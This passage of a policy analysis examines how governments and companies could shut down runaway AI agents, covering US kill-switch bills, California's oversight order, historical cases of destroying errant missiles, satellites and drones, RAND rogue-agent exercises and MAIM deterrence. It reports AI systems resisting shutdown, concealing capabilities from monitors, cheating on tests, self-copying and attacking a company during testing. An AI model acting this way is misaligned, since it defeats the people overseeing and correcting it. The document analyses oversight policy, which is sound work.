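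Diplomats are discussing autonomous weapons under the UN convention that regulates scattered landmines, and their drafts list self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation mechanisms among the possible ways to limit a weapon's operation. The designers set the conditions for such a mechanism in advance, so nobody has to give an order in the emergency, but that leaves open who should act if the mechanism fails.

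### What US officials can do now

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped its operators tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off its electricity fast enough. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be a court order, which could overcome a data centre operator's refusal but would take time. Forcing network companies to disconnect the site would involve many private firms and require legal powers that Colgan and colleagues describe as ill-suited, untested or both.

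Their conclusion applies to an emergency in which a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can identify. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if the system threatened civilisation. But an agent that is breaking into hospitals may not look like such a threat, and a utility asked to cut off a large customer would have good reason to want a lawful order first. Colgan and colleagues also warn that people may not agree in time that the system is out of control.

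Officials can move much faster against a company that obeys them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic, an AI developer, to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access for everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The department lifted the controls later that month.

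Neither model was a runaway. The concern was what people might do with them. But the episode shows that a shutdown can reach well beyond the order behind it, since the order named foreign nationals and American customers lost access too. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's criticism that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

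### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

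The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, at cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the whole system. CISA would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

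The Secretary could issue an order after finding that any of these had happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

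The required action must be proportionate to the incident, and the company must carry out its duties under the order "as soon as practicable", with no deadline in hours. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The government must then verify this by audit, inspection or other means. Outside verification guards against a company overlooking a version of its own model, as OpenAI did in July.

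A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order, if it files within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

A company that only just qualifies earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine for disobedience is roughly 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine is less than 15% of the daily revenue it would lose in a complete shutdown and would be a weak deterrent on its own. The government could also ask a federal court to compel compliance, but this brings back some of the delay the bill is meant to avoid.

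Sponsors introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### How the bill would have applied in July

The draft Lieu published is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. The draft fits that incident poorly.

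The bill excludes structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test. They then attacked a real company, so the government could argue that the attack took place outside the test, while OpenAI could argue that it was part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing". The bill also applies to technology that a company makes available to others, but most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The bill would more easily cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling.

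A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is too long for a case like this. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, 22 days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

The bill would also be hard to apply to the hypothetical case of a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model and runs it on leased machines. That firm might well earn less than $500 million from the system. The model's developer would probably be large enough but, under the licence in the scenario, would have no operational control over the adapted agent. The data centre's owner could stop the agent, but the bill lets the Secretary order this only if the owner is itself a covered company.

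### Unclear triggers and misuse

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026) that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

The House bill is fairly clear about who decides, but much less clear about when. Read literally, the fourth trigger could cover an agent that cheats on a customer's programming task to pass an automatic check, because the agent is pursuing a goal that nobody intended, even if the only harm is bad software. The threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage is more definite, but an order given after an agent reaches it may come too late. The text also requires that an incident has already occurred, so an official who only expects one would have to rely on the broader triggers.

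Broad triggers could be abused. An administration in a dispute with an AI company could treat a minor incident as a loss of control and suspend the company's main product. The order would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary who issued it would also be the first to judge an appeal on that point. If the company took its full 48 hours to appeal and the Secretary then took five days to decide, a complete shutdown would have lasted a week, costing a company with $50 billion in annual revenue nearly $1 billion. The Secretary would have to report the order to Congress but would have no deadline for doing so, and the order would have no expiry date.

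The sponsors made their case in July, three months before the Lawfare article. Lieu said in a statement announcing the bill that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, Roll Call reported. Moran wants AI to keep advancing while people keep the ability to control it. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, 2026) describes the power as covering systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Of the four triggers, only the one for deaths and economic damage requires any harm. Requiring serious harm, or a credible risk of it, for the other three would bring the text closer to its sponsors' description.

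The June export order is a better argument for the bill. It showed that officials can already cause a global shutdown without a law written for the purpose. A statute with named triggers, a duty to report to Congress and court review would restrain them more. But the bill leaves export controls unchanged, so an official who found its conditions inconvenient could still try to use an export order instead.

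There is also a good argument for the less controversial half of the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Congress could require companies to have a working shutdown switch without giving any official the power to order its use.

### Other proposals

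Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and leave its use to the companies, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill in the Senate on 16 September. Feldgoise and colleagues cite S. 5417 as a kill-switch proposal in the Senate.

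Kennedy needed the consent of every senator, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Paul argued that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. This objection is weaker against the House bill, which has computing and revenue thresholds. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected it as a further delay. The day before Kennedy's attempt, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect any of the pending AI bills to advance.

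Leaving the switch with companies protects them from a hostile government, but it does not help when a company fails to see the problem or does not want to lose revenue. OpenAI had the technical means to stop its test on 27 June.

California has gone further in planning than in law. *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances `Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that on 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up independent oversight of AI companies and advance the idea of an emergency shut-off. The order revived part of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). Five days after the order, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduced four outside advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield,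 Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Three of them have worked in the federal government or advised it on technology.

*Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) describes one proposal before the experts, which would place independent third parties inside AI companies to verify safety plans and assess test results. Like a launch range's safety staff, these people would be independent, but they could only check the company's work, not shut a system down. Giving them authority to pause a run would be closer to the launch model. The state set 16 November as the date for recommendations, which would not by themselves bind any company.

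| | AI Kill Switch Act (House) | AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | California executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company | Left to the recommendations |
| Trigger | Four kinds of incident, outside testing | Loss of human control, as Kennedy describes the aim | Not set; aimed at "rogue" models |
| What must stop | Whatever is proportionate, up to the whole system | An advanced model sold in the US | Frontier models, meaning the most advanced |
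| How fast | As soon as practicable | No time limit reported | Not set |
| Appeal | Petition within 48 hours; court review | No government order to appeal | Not set |
| Position | Introduced 23 July | Fast-track attempt blocked 16 September | Recommendations due 16 November |

A federal law could displace whatever California decides. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Blocking a model before release is a different power from stopping one that is already running, and it would not have helped with OpenAI's unreleased research model in July.

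The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The argument, given in the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, is that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. This is a fair objection to relying on a British switch for full protection, because a British minister cannot order an American developer to delete its model. It is a weaker objection to having a switch at all, because Britain has its own data centres, and a British order could reach a runaway agent using one of them wherever its developer was based.

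### Approval in advance or case by case

Under most of these proposals, somebody would decide during the emergency. The alternative is to agree beforehand on the conditions for a stop and let a junior employee or a machine act when those conditions arise. Industry already does this. Feldgoise and colleagues note that safety systems at refineries and chemical plants halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions.

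Advance approval reduces delay but is likely to cause more wrongful stops, since nobody takes a second look at each case. It is better when:

R × d × H > F × S

R is the number of real runaways a year, d is the hours saved on each, and H is the harm a runaway does per hour. F is the number of extra wrongful stops a year, and S is the harm each one does.

Suppose a company has two real runaways a year, and advance approval saves five and a half hours each time, about as long as OpenAI's responders took to begin stopping the runs after the alarm on 19 July. If a runaway does $1 million of harm an hour, the time saved is worth $11 million a year. Suppose also that advance approval causes 100 extra wrongful stops. It is then worthwhile if each costs less than $110,000. With the illustrative building from earlier, where one agent uses 200 of 20,000 chips, the answer depends on how much the stop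 covers:

| Stop approved in advance | Cost of one wrongful stop | Cost of 100 | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's 200 chips, for a day | $14,400 | $1.44 million | Advance approval |
| The whole building, counting rent only | $1.44 million | $144 million | Case by case |
| The whole building, counting customers' losses | $28.8 million | $2.88 billion | Case by case |

Approving the most expensive stop in advance would be worthwhile only if a runaway system did more than $260 million of harm an hour. Advance approval therefore suits small stops, while someone should normally review a large one first. A company could combine advance approval with review by letting a monitor pause an agent at once, with the pause ending after 24 hours unless an independent person extends it. This would keep the delay to minutes and limit a mistaken pause to a day.

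The calculation treats wrongful stops as honest mistakes, but an official who wants to punish a company will look for whichever procedure is easiest to misuse. Advance approval can restrain such an official if the conditions are narrow and outsiders can check them, as with "the agent used a password nobody issued to it." The condition "the agent pursued an unintended goal" does not meet that standard, and approving stops in advance on that basis would let an official act quickly with almost unlimited discretion. A case-by-case decision gives a second person the chance to refuse, though the June export order shows that such a decision can still cut off far more people than it names.

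Whoever controls the machines must also approve in advance. Companies can arrange much of this by contract, without waiting for Congress. A developer could license its model only to firms that let it suspend their copies, and a cloud provider could reserve the right to pause a customer's machine when another company reports an attack from it. In July, Hugging Face got Modal's help without a court order. The mid-sized firm's agent would have been far easier to stop if its licence had contained such a clause. But no contract covers a stolen copy of a model, and if that copy is running abroad, an American court order may not reach it either.

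## How destroying a system can start or widen a conflict

Other states may see very little of a runaway system or the attempt to stop it, but they react to what they see. A runaway that crosses a border can look like an attack, and a missile fired to destroy it can look like a weapons test. If the runaway comes down in another country, its owner may be able to destroy it only by using force there. In 2009, the US Air Force shot down its own armed Reaper drone before it could enter Tajikistan. India could not keep a missile that it launched by accident in 2022 from entering Pakistan.

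### A missile that India did not mean to fire

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but hurting nobody. It was very likely a BrahMos, a supersonic missile that India developed with Russia, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022).

India's explanation changed over time. Its Defence Ministry first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). In August the air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedure, Kadidal (2022) reported. It later told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box. The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing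 into Pakistan* adds that the convoy commander should have had them disconnected before the launcher moved. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, reports that another officer, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, alleged in court that two colleagues had overridden safety warnings on their screen. Sharma was defending his own conduct, so the allegation calls for some caution.

Pakistan's air force detected the missile at 18:43:43 local time, when it was still 104 kilometres inside India. The missile crossed the border three minutes later and crashed at 18:50:29. Indian officials said the launch site was near Ambala, almost 175 kilometres from where Pakistan's radar first detected it. At a little under a kilometre a second, the missile would have covered that distance in about three minutes, so Pakistan probably missed nearly a third of the flight.

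Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed people who said Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was amiss. The Indian government itself later contended that the accident could have led to war, according to Oneindia's *BrahMos missile landing in Pakistan* (2023).

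India did not use its military hotline to Pakistan. Bloomberg's sources said air force officials were busy shutting down missile systems to prevent further launches. Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March, and India acknowledged it only on 11 March, two days after the crash. A 1991 agreement required both countries to report airspace violations promptly, according to the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank. A separate agreement between the two countries requires notice of ballistic missile tests but not cruise missile tests.

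A call during the flight might have achieved little. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts the flight time of a BrahMos from northern or central India to Pakistani territory at two to five minutes, which is too short for a hotline conversation. But the danger continued after the missile landed. According to Indian media reports cited by the Federation of American Scientists, Pakistan put front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert and kept the bases on alert until 14 March. A call ten minutes after the crash could still have influenced whether Pakistan retaliated.

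A destruct command might have kept the missile out of Pakistan. The federation concluded from public information that the BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism. Dawn reported that Pakistan's Foreign Office asked India whether the missile had one and, if so, why it had not worked. The missile probably took about six minutes to reach the border, ample time to send a radio command if the crew recognises the mistake at once. Designers might still leave such a command out of a missile meant for war, because an enemy could learn to send it.

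### A satellite shot down with six days' notice

USA-193, an American spy satellite, stopped responding soon after its launch in December 2006. It was dead, so its owners could not steer it away from populated areas when it fell back to Earth. It carried 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms) of hydrazine, a toxic fuel, in a titanium tank. The fuel was probably frozen solid. NASA analysts concluded that the tank would survive re-entry and might release a poisonous cloud where it landed.

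Nicholas Johnson, NASA's chief scientist for orbital debris at the time, later wrote an article about the preparations, which Day examines in *Burning Frost, the view from the ground*. Johnson had raised the question of re-entry in early 2007, but the head of the agency that owned the satellite did not ask the military for help until early December. President George W. Bush heard the options on 8 January 2008 and later approved an interception. The Navy modified three missiles and three ships, and the planners waited until the space shuttle Atlantis had landed so that debris could not hit it. They also kept four transport aircraft and 90 people ready in case the tank reached the ground.

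On 20 February the cruiser USS Lake Erie fired one missile and hit the satellite about 246 kilometres above the Pacific. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated an 80 to 90 per cent chance that the missile had breached the tank (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing with Gen. Cartwright from the Pentagon*, 2008). Victoria Samson, a critic of missile defence, estimated that the operation cost $100 million (Via Satellite, *Critic Assails U.S. ASAT Shot*, 2008).

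The United States had announced the plan on 14 February, six days before the shot. It also briefed a UN subcommittee on space meeting in Vienna, and the State Department kept embassies informed during the night of the interception. Air & Space Magazine's *Satellite Shoot-Down* reports that Cartwright cited this openness as a difference between the US interception and China's destruction of one of its own weather satellites in January 2007.

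The two shots differed more in the debris they left. China hit its satellite at 860 kilometres, and by March 2008 the United States was tracking about 2,700 large fragments of it. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2008) counted 360 pieces of USA-193 in orbit the day after the shot and reported that most of the debris had come down within an hour. The NRO, which owned the satellite, expected the remaining pieces to re-enter within 40 days, but Jonathan's Space Pages' *Debris Cloud Catalog* dates the last re-entry to October 2009, 20 months after the shot. According to the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2008), the collision threw some fragments as high as 1,600 to 1,900 kilometres, and the NRO postponed one of its own launches to avoid them.

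Russia and China objected to the plan despite the notice. Gulf News' *Russia and China flay Pentagon's spy operation* reported that Russia's defence ministry called it an "attempt to move the arms race into space". Reuters' *China concerned by U.S. plan to shoot down ailing satellite with missile* (2008) reported that China's foreign ministry demanded that the United States promptly supply data so that other countries could take precautions. Advance notice may still have softened the reaction, as The Jerusalem Post's *China asks US for satellite downing data* suggests that China's response after the shot was mild because it had already registered its objections.

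Earlier disputes made the official explanation harder to believe. The Federation of American Scientists noted that China and Russia had circulated a draft treaty against weapons in space and the use of force against satellites about a week before the shot, and that the United States had shown little interest. In *The U.S. satellite shootdown*, Podvig (2008) called the interception an anti-satellite test and the safety case for it "completely unconvincing", arguing that fuel tanks almost never reach the ground intact and that outsiders could not check the American risk estimate because the satellite's details were secret.

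Johnson replied that titanium tanks routinely survive re-entry and that nobody in countless classified meetings had mentioned any motive except protecting people. Johnson's account of the hazard deserves more weight than Podvig's because only Johnson had seen the data. Johnson's account of the motives is weaker evidence, because Johnson took no part in discussions of international relations. Day suspects that some officials may have welcomed a chance to respond to China's test.

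Like Podvig, foreign governments knew when the shot would happen but could not verify the reason for it. They also had to consider what the United States could do afterwards. Cartwright promised that the Navy would remove the special software from its ships and missiles, but Day points out that engineers who had made the modifications in a few weeks could make them again.

### The drone that the United States left in Iran

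In late 2011, the CIA lost an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone, in Iran. Shane and Sanger (2011) reported in *Drone Crash in Iran Reveals Secret U.S. Surveillance Effort* that, according to Iranian officials, it had come down nearly 140 miles (225 kilometres) from the Afghan border. Iran claimed to have brought it down, while the Pentagon blamed a malfunction.

American officials considered three ways to keep the wrecked RQ-170 drone from Iranian engineers. According to Defense One's *US weighed 3 options for destroying downed RQ-170* (2011), commandos could retrieve it with help from allied agents inside Iran, a team could blow it up, or an aircraft could bomb it. The officials rejected all three. The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* quotes one official who told The Wall Street Journal that nobody "warmed up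 to" recovering or destroying the drone because either might lead to a larger incident, and that Iran could call a raid an act of war.

Officials hoped that Iran had not noticed the drone's crash, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Won't Recover Drone in Iran* (2011). Iranian media soon announced that Iran had shot down the drone.

Leaving the drone there was defensible, even though its secret technology would almost certainly be lost, because destroying it might have started a war, which would have done far more harm than losing the drone. Russia faced a different choice in 2024 because it was already at war with Ukraine when it shot down its own S-70 drone and fired a missile at the wreck.

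An AI agent with copies on foreign machines would present a similar problem, because breaking into a foreign data centre to delete a copy would be a cyberattack, whatever the motive. The urge to act might also be stronger than in 2011, because a copied agent could still be causing harm, while the drone was no longer doing anything.

### A cyberattack with no known author

The RAND exercises on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents tested how American decision-makers might respond before they knew who was responsible. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

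In the first turn, somebody had attacked vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had taken control of factories, and their motives were unknown.

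The four groups had a total of 50 places. Current or former government principals and staff filled 17, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The third group was mostly junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had government experience.

The preferred response depended on whom the participants blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | Treatment of China |
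|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member of the coalition |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Partner needed at once |

These responses are hard to combine. A government that mobilises its forces around Taiwan cannot easily ask China for help with its networks the same day. Participants also could not safely wait for proof, because uncertainty about further attacks led them to act more aggressively.

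They did identify some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of military communications and critical infrastructure, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government can take these steps on its own territory, so they are less likely to provoke anyone. But a country that suddenly isolates its military networks might appear to be preparing for war unless it explains what it is doing.

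In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agent but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which risked nuclear retaliation. All four also wanted international cooperation that included China.

The exercises are good evidence that attribution matters, since groups with very different members showed the same dependence on it. They are weaker evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the participants never had to react to China misunderstanding their moves. The organisers also told them in the second turn that AI agents were to blame, whereas a real government would have to establish this and then persuade others.

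The week between the two turns was realistic, since OpenAI took about a week to trace the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. OpenAI and Hugging Face had commercial reasons to cooperate. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, a week without an explanation would have been far more dangerous.

### Deterring rivals by threatening their AI projects

Some strategists want states to deliberately threaten one another's AI projects. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, described what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack one another because each could destroy the other in return.

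Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to build it might gain an advantage that its rivals could never overcome. The rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and each state would expect this and hold back from a race for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of sabotage, from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Physical attacks on data centres have already occurred, in the Iranian strikes on Amazon in March 2026.

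To try to make the arrangement stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states build data centres far from cities, make them more transparent to outsiders and tell each other in advance how they would escalate.

One objection is that rivals may not be able to tell when a project has become dangerous enough to attack, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues. An illustrative calculation shows how serious this could be. Suppose a state watches 20 foreign projects, one of which has crossed the line. Its intelligence service would correctly flag a dangerous project 90% of the time and would wrongly flag a harmless one 10% of the time. It can then expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones:

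0.9 / (0.9 + 1.9) ≈ 32%

About two-thirds of the projects it flagged would be harmless. If better monitoring cut the false alarm rate to 1%, about 83% of its alarms would be correct. This supports the reply in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that states can increase both their visibility and their capacity for sabotage. However, the inspections would have to reach the projects their owners most want to keep secret.

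An attack may also come too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recalls an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky for an international moratorium that its members would enforce by air strike if necessary. Such a moratorium and deterrence by sabotage both depend on there being a stage at which outsiders can detect progress and still prevent superintelligence by interrupting it. If the model's weights are already outside the data centre, destroying it is too late.

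*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises two problems with the deterrent. The threat will restrain the main decision-makers only if they already know of it and take it seriously. And if cyberattacks and sabotage are not feasible for some states, those states may see few ways to survive except more dangerous ones that risk nuclear escalation. The paper adds that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, so it is not necessarily safer than deterrence.

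*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues in reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained a decisive lead. On this view, states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine, so the useful question is how to make that less dangerous. This is a persuasive case for communication and monitoring, but a less persuasive one for relying on the threat of sabotage, because states can be tempted to attack without being deterred by the prospect of being attacked. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) sees a lot of hype in claims about how military AI will affect deterrence, and gives MAIM as an example.

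The owner of a runaway agent might need foreign help to find its copies. But to get that help, the owner would have to admit that it had built a powerful system and lost control of it, and fear of an uncontrolled AI could lead a rival to attempt sabotage. The owner would therefore have a motive to keep quiet for as long as containment seemed possible. States that want to deter one another with the threat of sabotage and still get early warning of accidents would have to promise that a prompt report would not by itself be grounds for an attack.

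Conversely, if an ordinary fault caused a government's AI data centre to fail suddenly, the government might assume that a rival had carried out its threat, and retaliate.

### Warnings in the time an AI incident allows

The three cases below differ in how much time the owner had, but also in when the owner knew that it was responsible:

| | USA-193, 2008 | Indian missile, 2022 | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 |
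|---|---|---|---|
| Owner knew the system was its own | From the start | From launch | About a week after the attack |
| Time in which to act | Months | Probably under ten minutes in flight | Several days |
| First public word | Six days before the shot | One day after the crash, from Pakistan | About three days after the attack ended, from Hugging Face |

Public notice of the kind the United States gave in 2008 would usually be too slow for an agent that was copying itself. At the illustrative doubling time of six hours, an agent that never ran out of machines would double 24 times in six days, a nearly 17-million-fold increase. An announcement could also warn the agent, which was not a concern with a dead satellite. Governments could still give much of the notice before any incident by telling one another which emergency measures they might take at home and how these would look from abroad.

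A telephone call takes far less time. In one hour, the number of copies would grow by about 12%. Participants in all four RAND runs wanted a back channel to China that both sides had set up and become familiar with before a crisis. In one run they pointed out that a rogue agent might have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the line would need equipment independent of the public networks.

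But a hotline is useful only if somebody is willing to use it. India and Pakistan had one in 2022, but India did not call after accidentally launching a missile. The two countries used it three years later to agree a ceasefire after four days of fighting, according to Herald Goa's *Moment of Crisis*. A standing rule could help, for example one requiring a duty officer to call within 30 minutes of an accidental launch or an agent's escape, without first asking superiors who might prefer to wait for the full facts. The officer would need to say only what had escaped and that nobody had ordered an attack. India knew at once that it had launched a missile, so it could have made such a call long before it announced the result of its inquiry more than five months later.

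In an AI incident, this rule fails if the owner does not know the agent is its own. The victim would then have to make the first call and ask other governments to check their companies' systems, instead of accusing them. Whoever received the call would need current records of which agents were running and which accounts they used.

Some drones send a transponder code to signal that they have lost their link. Developers could similarly give governments a signed list of an escaped agent's known accounts and network addresses, for victims to check against their own logs. An agent using stolen accounts would not appear on the list. The July agents attacked Hugging Face through another company's machine, so a list of OpenAI's own addresses would have identified only part of the activity.

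A state could also send a false signal by attacking deliberately and then claiming to have lost control of an agent. After the missile crash in 2022, Pakistan's national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, asked whether the launch had been inadvertent "or something more intentional", Dawn reported. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not consider an Indian inquiry sufficient and demanded a joint investigation, according to its *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022).

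Sharing evidence would make an honest claim more credible, but AI developers guard their models much as the United States guarded the design of USA-193. A government could first share the addresses the agent has used, the credentials it has stolen and the way it breaks in, which victims need to know to protect themselves. Recipients can check this information within hours, and it reveals little about how the model works.

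If copies are running abroad, the safest course is to ask the host country to stop them. In 2011 Iran was unlikely to destroy the American drone if asked, because it wanted to study it. A country with a rogue agent on its machines has a stronger reason to help, because the agent may be damaging those machines or using them to attack others. But the country might also want to keep the model. It could shut the agent down, keep the weights and report that it had deleted everything, and the owner would have no reliable way to check. The owner would probably do better to ask first for the agent to be stopped and negotiate over the weights afterwards.
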